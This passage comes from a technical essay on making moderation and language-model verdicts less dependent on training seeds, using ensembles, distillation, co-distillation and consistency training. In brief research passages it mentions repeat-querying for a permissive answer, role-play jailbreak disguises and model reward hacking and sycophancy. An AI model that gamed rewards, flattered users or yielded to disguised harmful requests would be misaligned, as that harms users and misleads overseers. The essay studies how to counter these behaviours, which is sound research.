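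A lottery on every query gives users who repeat a request more chances at a permissive answer. If only 30% of versions would permit a harmful request, a user who asks three times has a 66% chance of getting at least one permissive answer. Some people may still find the lottery fairer, since it gives all users the same chance on each query.

A student that always gives its top answer would permit the 70/30 request every time, as the majority of versions would. The two match because each version in the example gives its answer 100% probability. When the versions differ in confidence, the average's top answer can differ from the majority's, as it did with the five moderation models.

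When a language model answers in free text, a temperature of zero may not produce the likeliest verdict, because the model picks the likeliest next token. For example, permissive answers might begin with "Sure" (0.28), "Here" (0.22) or "Yes" (0.20), while all refusals begin with "Sorry" (0.30). The model would then start with "Sorry" even though permissive answers have 70% of the probability. A temperature of zero also reduces the instability that Larsen found but doesn't remove all of it. At a temperature of 1, changing only the sampling seed changed the label on 13–24% of harmful requests, depending on the model.

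### Why averages vary less

Averaging makes a model less dependent on chance for the same reason that a larger sample makes a survey more reliable. Suppose that on some input the versions' probabilities vary around a mean *m* with variance $s^2$. The expected squared difference between two independent versions is $2s^2$. An average of *k* independent versions has variance $s^2/k$, so two such averages, each built from its own *k* versions, differ by

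$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar p-\bar p')^2\big]=\frac{2s^2}{k}.$$

If $s^2$ is 0.04, the expected squared difference is 0.08 between two single versions and 0.016 between two averages of five. The typical gap in probability shrinks from about 0.28 to about 0.13.

Averaging a handful of versions reduces churn least for inputs whose mean probability is closest to the borderline. If the versions' probabilities follow a roughly bell-shaped curve around 0.7, two single versions give opposite verdicts about 27% of the time, while two averages of five versions each do so only 2.5% of the time. If the mean is 0.55, averaging lowers the rate of opposite verdicts only from 48% to 41%.

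The error of the mean itself stays, however many versions one averages. If the right probability is *t*, the expected squared error of the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar p-t)^2\big]=(m-t)^2+\frac{s^2}{k}.$$

When *t* is 0.8 and the versions centre on 0.3, using five versions instead of one reduces the error from 0.29 to 0.258, but no number of versions can bring it below 0.25. The versions share this remaining error, which statisticians call bias.

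For the KL divergence, the effect of averaging depends on whether log-probabilities or probabilities are averaged. Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling over Classifiers*, show that averaging log-probabilities reduces the variance and leaves the bias unchanged, as above. Averaging probabilities can make the bias larger or smaller. It made the bias smaller in their image-classification experiments, and they suggest that this may be part of the reason ensembles work so well.

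Gupta and colleagues also explain why some of what looks like bias may be chance. Developers usually have only one training set, so they vary only the seed. The versions then share whatever is peculiar to that sample, so comparing them understates the variance and overstates the bias by the same amount.

Suppose that of the 0.04 variance, 0.01 comes from the seed and 0.03 from the data. Two averages of five runs on the same data then have an expected squared difference of only 2 × 0.01/5 = 0.004, so the average looks very stable. If the second five runs used newly collected data instead, the expected squared difference would be 2 × (0.03 + 0.002) = 0.064, and more seeds could never bring it below 0.06. Similarly, averaging fine-tuning runs that all start from one pretrained model can't remove the variance from pretraining.

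### How many versions are enough?

The formula $2s^2/k$ applies to plain averages of independent versions. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, give a more general way to predict how far two training runs will disagree. They measure the disagreement *D* between two models as the expected squared difference between their predictions, and each model's accuracy by its mean squared error (MSE). For any two models,

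$$D=2\,\big(\mathrm{MSE}_1+\mathrm{MSE}_2-2\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{average}}\big),$$

where the last term is the error of a model that predicts the midpoint between them. The proof takes one line. If the two models' errors on an input are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the midpoint's error is $(r_1+r_2)/2$, and $(r_1-r_2)^2=2r_1^2+2r_2^2-(r_1+r_2)^2$.

For example, if the right answer is 1 and the two predictions are 0.9 and 0.5, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25. The midpoint, 0.7, has a squared error of 0.09. The formula gives 2 × (0.26 − 0.18) = 0.16, which is the square of 0.4, the difference between the predictions.

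The identity means that if averaging two models would barely improve accuracy, the models must already nearly agree, even if both are badly wrong. The proof uses the averaged model only for comparison, so nobody has to build it.

Eaton and colleagues apply this to *stacking*, which trains *k* models separately and then uses linear regression to find the weighted combination of their predictions with the smallest error. Let $R_k$ be the expected error of the best combination of *k* models. If two developers each build a stack from their own *k* models, then

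$$\mathbb{E}[D]\le 4\,(R_k-R_{2k}).$$

To prove it, they imagine pooling the two developers' models. The best combination of all 2*k* models is at least as accurate as the midpoint between the two stacks, because that midpoint is one possible combination. All the models come from the same process, so each developer's set is a random half of the pool. The gap in error between a stack and the pooled combination is therefore, on average, what a developer would gain by doubling *k*, and the midpoint identity turns that gap into a limit on disagreement. Eaton and colleagues also construct cases in which the disagreement comes arbitrarily close to the limit, so no factor smaller than 4 would work in general.

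Plain averages fit the same pattern. Doubling *k* reduces their expected error by $s^2/k-s^2/2k=s^2/2k$. Four times this reduction is $2s^2/k$, which equals the disagreement calculated earlier.

The bound suggests that developers can keep doubling the number of models, measuring the error on held-out data each time, until another doubling barely reduces it. At that point, retraining also changes the predictions little. For example, if the error is 0.120 with five models and 0.117 with ten, the expected squared distance between the predictions of two independently built stacks of five should be no more than 0.012.

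A suitable *k* always exists, but the guarantee is weak. An error between 0 and 1 can fall by 0.1 at most ten times, so some *k* up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 must have a drop of 0.1 or less. That only limits *D* to 0.4, so two probabilities could still typically differ by more than 0.6. Eaton and colleagues expect real error curves to flatten much sooner.

The same bound holds for single neural networks, with the number of internal units in place of *k*, provided that training finds nearly the best network of that size. This may help explain why larger models tend to agree more from one run to the next, even without an ensemble. It is less clear how quickly agreement improves with size. Studies of large networks suggest that error falls as a power of size, with exponents between about 0.05 and 0.5. Halving the bound would take a network four times as large if the exponent is 0.5, and about a million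 times as large if it is 0.05.

A flat error curve is evidence that the models agree, but they may all be inaccurate, since a much better model may be too rare to have turned up yet. *D* is also an average over all inputs, so a value of 0.01 could mean that two models differ slightly everywhere, or that they give completely opposite answers on 1% of inputs and agree on the rest. If value-laden inputs are a small part of the held-out data, the curve can flatten while the verdicts on them still depend on the seed. Developers should measure disagreement on those inputs separately. They don't need to know the right answers, because *D* depends only on the two models' predictions.

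## How does distilling several versions into one model work?

An ensemble has to run every version on every input, which multiplies the cost of each answer. Distillation pays for the extra versions once, during training, and goes as follows:

1. Train *k* versions of the model.
2. Gather a *transfer set*, the inputs on which the student will copy the versions. These inputs don't need labels.
3. Run every version on every input in the set, store the probabilities and combine them into the consensus target.
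4. Train the student to reproduce the target.

Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil introduced the idea in *Model Compression* (2006) by training one small neural network to mimic a large ensemble. Urban, Geras and colleagues reported in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to Be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016) that the small network was often as accurate as the ensemble while using a thousandth as many parameters. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the method its current form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), adding a temperature and a weight that balances the teacher's outputs against the original labels.

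Urban and colleagues followed the same steps with image classifiers. They trained 129 networks with different settings and combined 16 of them by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities, the geometric rule from the previous section. The ensemble classified 93.8% of test pictures correctly, compared with 92.8% for the best single network. They then made many randomly cropped and recoloured copies of the training pictures, saved the ensemble's outputs on them and trained smaller student networks to match those outputs. Students with one to four convolutional layers (layers that scan a picture for local patterns) were all more accurate than similar networks trained on the labels.

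### The loss and what soft targets add

Let *t* be the consensus target, *h* the student's probabilities and *y*\* the label. The loss on one example is

$$L=-\alpha\log h(y^*)-(1-\alpha)\,\tau^2\sum_y t_\tau(y)\log h_\tau(y),\qquad t_\tau(y)=\frac{t(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}t(y')^{1/\tau}},$$

with $h_\tau$ defined in the same way. The first term is the ordinary loss on the label, and α, between 0 and 1, sets its weight. For inputs without labels, α is zero. The second term is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the target. Apart from the factor τ² and a constant that the student can't affect, it is the KL divergence with the target first.

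The temperature τ flattens both distributions during training. If the consensus gives "remove" 0.90, "add a warning" 0.09 and "permit" 0.01, a temperature of 4 turns these into about 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17. A student that matched the target exactly at one temperature would match it at all of them, so the choice of temperature matters only when the match is imperfect. Higher temperatures put more weight on matching the unlikely answers. The factor τ² keeps the second term's influence from shrinking as the temperature rises.

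These probabilities are *soft targets*, and they contain information that a label lacks. Suppose a post is labelled "toxic" and five versions assign that verdict probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. Training on the label pushes the student towards certainty, while training on the average, 0.6, teaches it that the post is a close call. When there are more than two possible answers, soft targets also rank the alternatives, so the student can learn that a warning was the second most likely answer.

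Distilling from several teachers can also improve a model more than distilling from any one of them. *FLMNet* (2026) takes a trained model that predicts clicks on advertisements and distils into it other models trained with different seeds. Using five teachers together lowered the model's loss by 0.00072. With only one of the five, the change in loss ranged from −0.00012 to +0.00007.

Keeping the labels in the loss can let one annotator overturn the consensus on contested inputs, where another annotator might have chosen a different label. At a temperature of 1, the ideal student's output is a weighted average of the label and the consensus. If the consensus gives "toxic" a probability of 0.6, an annotator labelled the post "not toxic" and α is 0.5, the student should give "toxic" a probability of only 0.3.

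### Distillation as a limit on churn

Developers who update a model often want the new one to be as accurate as possible without changing too many answers. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, proved that this is the same problem as distilling from the old model. Write *t* for the old model's probabilities and *r*(*y*) for the chance that the correct label is *y*. The new model *h* should have the smallest expected loss among those whose average KL divergence from *t* stays under a limit. The standard approach is to put a price μ on each unit of divergence and minimise the total. On a given input, leaving out a constant, the total is

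$$-\sum_y r(y)\log h(y)-\mu\sum_y t(y)\log h(y)=-(1+\mu)\sum_y\frac{r(y)+\mu\,t(y)}{1+\mu}\log h(y).$$

This is an ordinary loss with a mixed target, so the best answer is the mixture itself:

$$h=\alpha r+(1-\alpha)t,\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+\mu}.$$

The distillation loss with a temperature of 1 has the same solution. A stricter limit on churn raises the penalty μ, which lowers the weight α on the labels.

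The limit applies to divergence, not to the share of verdicts that change. Moving a probability from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses the verdict with a divergence of only 0.0008, while moving it from 0.95 to 0.60 leaves the verdict the same with a divergence of 0.33. A tight limit can therefore allow many reversed verdicts among borderline cases, which are the most likely to depend on the seed.

In practice, distillation still reduced churn substantially. Jiang and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 examples, retrained it on 2,000 and repeated this 100 times for each dataset. They then compared the lowest churn each method reached without being less accurate than retraining from scratch. Distillation cut churn from 18.2% to 9.0% on data about electricity prices and from 52.0% to 29.1% on small photographs. The method from *Launch and Iterate*, which copies the old model only where that model was right,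 reached 18.2% and 45.8%. Copying the old model everywhere worked better, and it suits moral disputes because it doesn't require knowing which of the old model's answers were right.

The teacher in these experiments was a single model, so the student copied any behavior that came from that model's random seed. But the derivation doesn't depend on where *t* comes from. If *t* is the consensus of several versions, training with the same loss aims for the most accurate model within a set distance of that consensus. Limiting the distance has a drawback with either kind of teacher. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) points out that a student tied too closely to its teacher learns less from new data.

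### Why students still disagree

An early test on language gave discouraging results. Hidey, Liu and Goel (2022), in *Reducing Model Churn*, studied semantic parsers, which turn a spoken request into a command that an assistant can carry out. When a user asked whether a drive through the Sierra Nevada would need snow tyres, the parser from one training run produced a command to get the weather, and the parser from another produced a command to get road conditions. They repeated each method ten times and counted the requests on which all ten runs gave exactly the same output.

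| Dataset | Single model | Ensemble of three | Student of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP | 75.5% | 86.2% | 76.2% |
| TOPv2 | 78.2% | 88.2% | 78.8% |
| MTOP | 73.6% | 84.4% | 71.4% |
| SNIPS | 80.3% | 84.6% | 83.5% |

On the three larger datasets, the students lost nearly all of the ensemble's gain in consistency, and on MTOP they were less consistent than ordinary models. Distillation did better when Hidey and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training labels with another model's plausible mistakes. Agreement on TOP rose from 65.1% to 72.4%, close to the ensemble's 74.5%, but agreement on MTOP rose by only about one point, compared with fifteen for the ensemble. These parsers had about 14 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a current large language model, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest, though the causes of the remaining disagreement still apply.

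One cause is the student's own seed. Distillation changes what the student aims at but doesn't fix where it starts. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026), which distils a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, lists what the seed still decides there: the starting weights of the added parts that training adjusts, and the order of the examples in each pass. In the notation of the previous section, let $u^2$ be the variance that the student's training adds, independently of the teachers. Two students, each taught by its own *k* versions, then have an expected squared difference of

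$$2\left(\frac{s^2}{k}+u^2\right).$$

With $s^2=0.04$, $u^2=0.02$ and five teachers, this is 0.056, against 0.08 for two single versions. More teachers could never bring it below 0.04.

The student's seed doesn't always matter this much. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) reports on models that learn grammar from unlabelled sentences. The experiments used seven pools of 24 models each. In four pools the models differed only in seed, and in the other three they also differed in data split. Single models scored from 0.01 to 1.00, while the students distilled from the pools all scored between 0.84 and 0.99. Distillation clearly eliminated the very low scores here, though students with similar scores may still have given different answers. No pool's consensus scored higher than the best single model in that pool.

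A student may also fail to match its teachers. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, distilled an ensemble of five image classifiers into one classifier of the same design. Even with the best of the many ways they tried to vary the training pictures, the student and the ensemble gave the same top answer on only 86% of test pictures. Students trained to copy a separate teacher often agreed with the ensemble nearly as well, so much of that 86% probably comes from the student and the ensemble both being right.

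A student with the same design as its single teacher is in principle large enough to copy it perfectly. Yet when Stanton and colleagues tried this with a smaller network, the student and teacher agreed on only 79% of the pictures, even though these were the ones used for distillation. Training about 17 times as long raised this to 83%. They then started the student from a blend of the teacher's finished weights and random ones. With a quarter of the teacher's weights in the blend, the student still got stuck in a poor solution, but with three eighths it reached nearly 100% agreement. Training had failed to find the perfect copy because it started too far away. In more recent experiments in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), students also always fell short of full agreement with their teachers.

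The remaining cause is the transfer set, because a student copies its teachers only on the kinds of input it sees there. Stanton and colleagues split a training set in half and trained the teachers on one half. Students distilled on the half the teachers hadn't seen matched them more closely than students distilled on the teachers' half, and students distilled on both halves matched them best, with about 85% agreement. But adding unfamiliar pictures made the targets harder to fit, and random noise or unrelated pictures made the students worse.

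Versions tend to agree on their own training data because they have all learned the same labels, so their soft targets there give less information about which inputs are close calls. Hidey and colleagues distilled on the training data, which may partly explain their weak results. For value-laden inputs, a better transfer set would contain many new, realistic and disputed cases, such as borderline posts and requests that some versions refuse. Because these cases need no labels, the versions can help to find them. If the transfer set contained only everyday requests, the student's behaviour on disputed cases would depend mostly on its own random seed.

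### Reconciling the versions first

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, correct the versions until they agree, rather than averaging them as they are. When two versions disagree widely over a group of cases, at least one must be wrong about the group, and data kept out of training can show which. The paper proposes distilling the reconciled predictions into one interpretable model.

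The main procedure picks the two models that disagree most and finds the cases where one gives clearly higher probabilities than the other. It takes whichever model predicts those cases worse and shifts that model's predictions partway towards the true labels and partway towards the average of all the models. It keeps the shift only if the error falls, then moves on to other pairs.

Suppose two models put the risk of reoffending at 0.70 and 0.40 for a group in which 45% reoffended, and the average of all the models is 0.50. The first model is further off. If the labels and the average have equal weight, its predictions for the group drop by 0.225, to 0.475.

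Haghighat and colleagues tried this on sets of 25 models predicting income, reoffending, house moves and travel time. The share of cases on which two models' probabilities differed by more than 0.05 fell by 90.5% to 99.8%. Accuracy ranged from 0.7% lower to 2.6% higher than that of a plain average of the models. However, they report no experiment with the distillation step, so it is unknown how much of this agreement a student model would keep.

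The approach is harder to apply to moral judgments. Whether someone reoffended is on record, but the "true label" of a borderline post is an annotator's opinion, so the corrections would pull every version towards the opinions of whoever labelled the held-out data. Haghighat and colleagues also offer an optional first step that flips training labels when the models jointly contradict them. This makes sense for clerical errors, but on a moral question it could overwrite the label of the one annotator who noticed something the models missed.

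### Distilling language models

A language model's answer is a long series of choices, so its developer has to decide which text the student learns from. In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), Song and Zheng describe three main options:

- Word by word: the student reads a fixed text and matches the teacher's probabilities for each next token.
- On whole answers: the teacher writes complete answers and the student trains on them as ordinary text, without needing the teacher's probabilities.
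- On the student's own outputs: the teacher scores each token of an answer that the student wrote. This is the on-policy method from the previous section.

The on-policy method addresses errors that build up as the student writes. A student trained only on its teacher's text has no guidance once it writes something the teacher wouldn't have, such as an answer that half refuses and half complies. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the answer's length. But Song and Zheng note that even a good teacher can give misleading guidance when it has to continue from a student's mistake.

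Training a student on whole answers has worked when the versions differ only in their random seed. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained eight language models of 300 million parameters on the same 200 million tokens, changing only the starting weights and data order. They generated text from the ensemble by averaging the models' log-probabilities, then trained a new model of the same size on this text mixed with the original data. The best single model had a loss of 3.57, the ensemble 3.32 and the student 3.36, so the student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) proves that a student can keep the ensemble's rate of learning when it trains on reasoning steps chosen by majority vote, using only unlabelled prompts. However, the student doesn't learn how close each vote was,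 because it sees only the winning step.

The best method depends on the size of the teachers. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) distils specialist models into a student with 1.7 billion parameters. When the teachers had 8 billion, training on whole answers recovered 99.3% of their skill at tool-use tasks, but lowered scores on unrelated tasks by 14.8 points. Training on the student's own outputs recovered only 73.3%, but lowered those scores by 3.3 points. When the teachers were the same size as the student, all the methods recovered 96% to 98%. Alternative versions are normally as large as their student, so the choice of method may matter less for them.

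Developers already distil several teachers into one language model, but mostly to combine their skills. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) trained six specialists from one checkpoint, then used each to teach the student in its own field. The student recovered 97.0% of the specialists' average gain. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on another language model, describes the same arrangement with seven specialists. Each prompt goes to only one specialist, so different teachers' answers to the same question are never averaged. If a specialist would refuse a request only because of its random seed, the student learns to refuse it too.

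These systems still offer practical lessons for consensus training. Liang and colleagues start the student from the average of its own weights and the specialists', which makes the specialists' guidance easier to learn from. This fits Stanton and colleagues' finding that a student needs to start near its teacher. Averaging should also work for versions fine-tuned from one base model, but probably not for versions pretrained separately, whose weights are too far apart to average well. Teachers given equal weight can still have very unequal influence on the student. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Teacher Assignment* that feedback from the instruction-following specialist varied several times more than feedback from the mathematics specialist and dominated the student's training.

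Training towards a consensus would require every version to score every token the student writes, instead of having one specialist score the response to each prompt. A limited search found no study that distils separately trained versions of a language model and then measures how consistently the students handle value-laden inputs. Kim and colleagues come closest, but they measured loss and accuracy on general benchmarks, not whether two students agree.

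Suitable models are already public. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses several families, including Pythia and DataDecide, whose members differ only in random seed. Researchers could fine-tune such models for moderation and distil two separate groups of them into one student each. They could then compare the churn between the two students with the churn between two single versions. Distilling one group twice, with different student seeds, would show how much of the remaining churn comes from the student's own training.

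Distilling *k* versions takes *k* + 1 training runs, plus a pass of every version over the transfer set. Hidey and colleagues' three-model ensemble therefore required four times as much training as a single model, while training two models jointly required twice as much. Each new release also requires the extra training again. Adam and colleagues describe ELODI, a method that distils an ensemble's average to reduce churn between an old model and its replacement. It needs an ensemble for each model. For a large language model, repeating only the fine-tuning is feasible, but the consensus then still depends on a single pretraining run.

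## Can versions be trained to agree with each other from the start?

Distillation can start only after all the versions have been trained, and the student's own seed then reintroduces some of the randomness that averaging removed. *Co-distillation* combines the two stages by training two models of the same design side by side from different starting weights. Each is trained on its ordinary loss plus an agreement regulariser, which penalises the distance between the two models' outputs. After training, the developer keeps one model and discards the other.

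### The objective

Let $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ be the two models' probabilities for an input *x*, and let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be their ordinary losses on the labels. The form of co-distillation in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* minimises

$$L_1+L_2+\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_1(x_i)\,\|\,p_2(x_i)\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_2(x_i)\,\|\,p_1(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

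over the *n* training inputs. Adding the KL divergence in both orders gives the *symmetric KL*, which treats the two models alike. If one model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.6, the symmetric KL is about 0.20. The label doesn't appear in this term, so the models can reduce it just as well by agreeing on a wrong answer as by agreeing on a right one.

The weight β controls how strongly training penalizes disagreement. At zero, the procedure trains two ordinary versions. If β is very large, agreement matters more than accuracy, and the two models can agree perfectly by giving one fixed answer to every input. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, found that a weight suited to small chemistry networks cut the accuracy of a pretrained image model by 26 percentage points.

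In the image experiments of *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, the best weights for the disagreement term were between 0.01 and 0.06. At 0.06, the disagreement between predictions of 0.8 and 0.6 adds 0.012 to the loss. If the post's label is "toxic", the two models' ordinary losses add up to 0.73, so the label still influences each model far more than the other model does.

The weight also warms up, rising linearly from zero to β. Both models are close to guessing at first, so copying each other teaches them little and can lower their final accuracy. But the researchers believe the models should start to align before they diverge too far. They found that a gradual rise reduced churn more than switching the penalty on at full strength after a delay.

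The delayed switch comes from *Large Scale Distributed Neural Network Training Through Online Distillation* (Anil, Pereyra and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the name co-distillation. In this method, each model learns to match the other's predictions, which are treated as a fixed target. The predictions can even come from an old checkpoint, which helps when the two models train on separate groups of machines. A delay of 50 training steps did little harm. The later paper updates both models in the same step, so that each moves towards the other, and this gave better results.

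### How much churn it removes

Anil and colleagues mainly wanted to speed up training, but they also tested whether co-distillation made predictions more repeatable. They trained a small network to predict clicks on advertisements, using about 43 million examples, and repeated each method five times. The predicted probabilities differed by an average of 0.029 between two ordinary networks, 0.022 between two ensembles of two networks each, and 0.019 between two co-distilled networks. Co-distillation therefore reduced the difference by about 35% compared with ordinary training.

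That is roughly what averaging would achieve. Averaging two independent versions should shrink the typical gap between repeats by a factor of √2, from 0.029 to about 0.021. Both measured figures match this within their margins of error, which are about 0.002 each. Co-distilling two networks therefore seems to give about the same stability as a two-network ensemble, but with only one network to run afterwards.

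*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* tested the method more thoroughly on image classifiers. The penalty trains the two models in a pair to agree, so their agreement doesn't show that the method makes predictions reproducible. For example, one pair of moderation models might both label a post "toxic" while another pair both label it "not toxic", so the verdict would still depend on the seed. The researchers therefore repeated the whole procedure ten times, took one model from each pair, and measured churn between these models.

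The table shows results for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 categories. Training compute is in multiples of one ordinary run.

| Method | Training cost | Models to run afterwards | Churn, CIFAR-100 | Churn, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 26.8% | 15.2% |
| Ensemble of two | 2 | 2 | 20.2% | 11.1% |
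| Student of two teachers | 3 | 1 | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Co-distillation, symmetric KL | 2 | 1 | 17.7% | 11.5% |

Co-distillation removed about a third of the churn on CIFAR-100 and a quarter on ImageNet. Accuracy also rose, from 73.3% to 76.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 76.0% to 76.7% on ImageNet. Co-distillation had lower churn than the two-teacher student on all five datasets in the paper and took two thirds as much training. Distillation from five or ten teachers might have done better, but the paper doesn't test it.

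Some of the added agreement was on wrong answers. The paper reports churn separately for pictures that a model classified correctly and pictures that it got wrong, so one can calculate how often two runs made the same mistake. On CIFAR-100, the share of pictures that both runs got right rose from about 64.9% to 69.6%, while the share on which both gave the same wrong answer rose from about 8.4% to 12.7%. Shared mistakes therefore made up nearly half of the extra agreement on CIFAR-100, and about two thirds on ImageNet.

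One would expect this from reducing variance. If most versions lean towards the wrong answer on a picture, a few will still get it right by chance, and without the effect of chance those exceptions disappear. Co-distillation thus turns some arbitrary errors into shared errors, which a developer can no longer find by comparing versions. The developer can still find them for photographs by checking the labels, but not for moral questions that have no agreed label.

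Neither paper measured churn on value-laden inputs. Anil and colleagues co-distilled language models, but in those experiments they measured how quickly the models learned, not whether repeated runs agreed. More recent work on training language models together has other aims. In *Be My Tutor* (2026), two models take turns writing feedback on each other's answers so that both improve at two subjects. Each learns from the other's comments, with no penalty for giving different answers.

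The method would be fairly simple to apply to a moderation model, since a developer could fine-tune two copies of one base model side by side. But as with distillation, the result would depend on a single pretraining run.

### Lowering churn by raising confidence

A model's margin is the gap between its two highest probabilities. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* proves that two models can give different answers only if the total difference between their probabilities is larger than the smaller of their margins. Churn can therefore be reduced by co-distillation, which shrinks the difference between the models, or by an *entropy penalty*, which widens the margins by making each model more confident.

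Entropy, which measured disagreement between judges in the study of ambiguous rules, here measures how unsure a single model is. With $H(p)$ for the entropy of a model's probabilities, the penalised loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,L+\alpha\,H(p),$$

averaged over the training inputs, where α sets how strongly training favours confidence.

The penalty alone barely reduced churn, from 26.8% to about 26.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 15.2% to 14.9% on ImageNet. Adding it to co-distillation lowered churn by a further 0.6 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 0.4 on ImageNet.

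It also made the models' confidence less accurate. When a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives with, for example, 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 15.2 to 17.4 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and from 3.7 to 6.2 on ImageNet. Co-distillation alone reduced the gap to 11.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.4 on ImageNet.

An entropy penalty is hardest to justify on contested questions. It applies to one model at a time, so it pushes each version further in the direction it already leans and can't bring conflicting versions to the same answer. Suppose two versions learn from different samples of annotators. In one sample 60% call a type of post toxic, and in the other 40% do. With the ordinary loss, the ideal outputs are 0.60 and 0.40. With α at 0.4, the value that worked best on one of the five datasets, they become about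 0.73 and 0.27. The verdicts still conflict, and the gap between the probabilities has more than doubled.

The penalty also hides how close the call was. A platform might have sent the post to a human moderator at a probability of 0.60, but it is less likely to do so at 0.73. A small reduction in churn doesn't seem worth losing that information.

### Penalties for other kinds of variation

Several related methods also penalise differences between outputs, but they don't all deal with differences between versions.

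Deep mutual learning (2017) is very close to co-distillation. It trains networks together to match each other's probabilities, so it acts on the same variation, which comes from starting weights and data order. It was meant to raise accuracy, and its inventors reported better results than with ordinary distillation. Anil and colleagues traced this advantage to the teacher in ordinary distillation, which had fitted its training data too closely, so its outputs added little to the labels. When they used an earlier checkpoint of the teacher, the accuracy of ordinary distillation rose from 69.5% to 70.7%, the same as training the networks together.

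R-Drop, from 2021, needs only one network. It passes each input through the network twice, with dropout switching off different parts each time, and penalises the symmetric KL divergence between the two outputs. This targets the variation that dropout causes within a single training run. A run with different starting weights can still settle on a different answer, because the penalty doesn't compare outputs across runs.

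*Consistency training* targets variation in the input. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) defines it as training a language model to behave similarly across related inputs, such as several wordings of one question. *Position* (2026) argues for this kind of training and extends it to some differences between users. It argues that a model's answers to certain prompts shouldn't depend on the user's apparent race, gender or social class.

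One approach trains a model to give altered versions of a prompt the same answer it gave to the plain version. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied it to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They took harmful requests that the model refused when asked directly but fulfilled when they were disguised, for example as role-play, and trained it to give its original refusal to the disguised versions too. On one test, the success rate of such disguises fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful.

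The method assumes that the model's answer to the plain prompt is a good one. Irpan and colleagues warn that if it isn't, the training could make the model consistently unsafe, and they removed prompts that the model didn't handle safely to begin with. If the model refuses the plain version of a borderline request only because of its seed, consistency training extends that arbitrary refusal to every variant.

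Another approach, used in *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025), is to put each question to a model in 4 to 15 wordings and train it to give the majority answer to all of them. An added penalty pulls less confident and dissenting answers towards the confident majority. Across 11 datasets, agreement between wordings rose by 11.6% on average, and F1, a measure of accuracy, rose by 8.9%. Training on the majority answer without the penalty already raised F1 by 8.4%, so the penalty contributed little to accuracy. The method skips any question where no answer wins more than half of the wordings, which may leave out some of the most contested questions.

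Later results cast more doubt on agreement penalties. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) fine-tuned four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with unfamiliar tasks. One method penalised differences between a model's outputs for different wordings of a prompt. In two of the models, this brought the outputs closer together on familiar tasks than any other method did, but the advantage disappeared on the new tasks. Training on varied wordings, with one template in each batch of examples, usually worked as well or better. A gap of 40–57% remained between performance on the best and worst wordings, whatever the method. The largest models had 8 billion parameters, and most tasks had short, fixed answers, so the penalty might do better with larger models or more open-ended tasks.

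Consistency training can also strengthen bad behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods on models they had trained to misbehave. Two of the methods reduced *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 80% of runs. But every method increased *sycophancy* (agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong) more often than it reduced it, with reductions in only 12–42% of runs, depending on the method. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses behaviour that changes easily from one prompt or sample to the next and reinforces behaviour that is already stable.

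Irpan and colleagues had found that two of the same methods reduced sycophancy. The results may differ because they started with ordinary chat models, while Africa and Mani started with models trained to confirm users' answers. In both cases, the training targets came from the model itself, so the outcome depended on how the model behaved before this training.

For the same reason, making each version consistent across wordings can make the versions disagree more with one another. Suppose version A permits a request in three of five wordings and version B permits it in two of five. If one user asks A and another asks B, each with a randomly chosen wording, they get different answers 52% of the time. If the developer then trains each version to always give its own majority answer, A always permits the request and B always refuses it, so the two users always get different answers. The verdict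 now depends on the seed instead of the wording. The developer could avoid this by taking the majority over several versions as well as several wordings, but that requires training those versions.

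## Can one training run stand in for many?

Distillation and co-distillation need at least two training runs, and few developers can afford to pretrain a large language model twice. Self-ensembling is meant to provide the benefit of several versions from a single run by averaging over different states of one network as if they were separate versions. The network passes through thousands of slightly different states as it trains, and switching off random parts of it produces many more.

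### Learning from a running average

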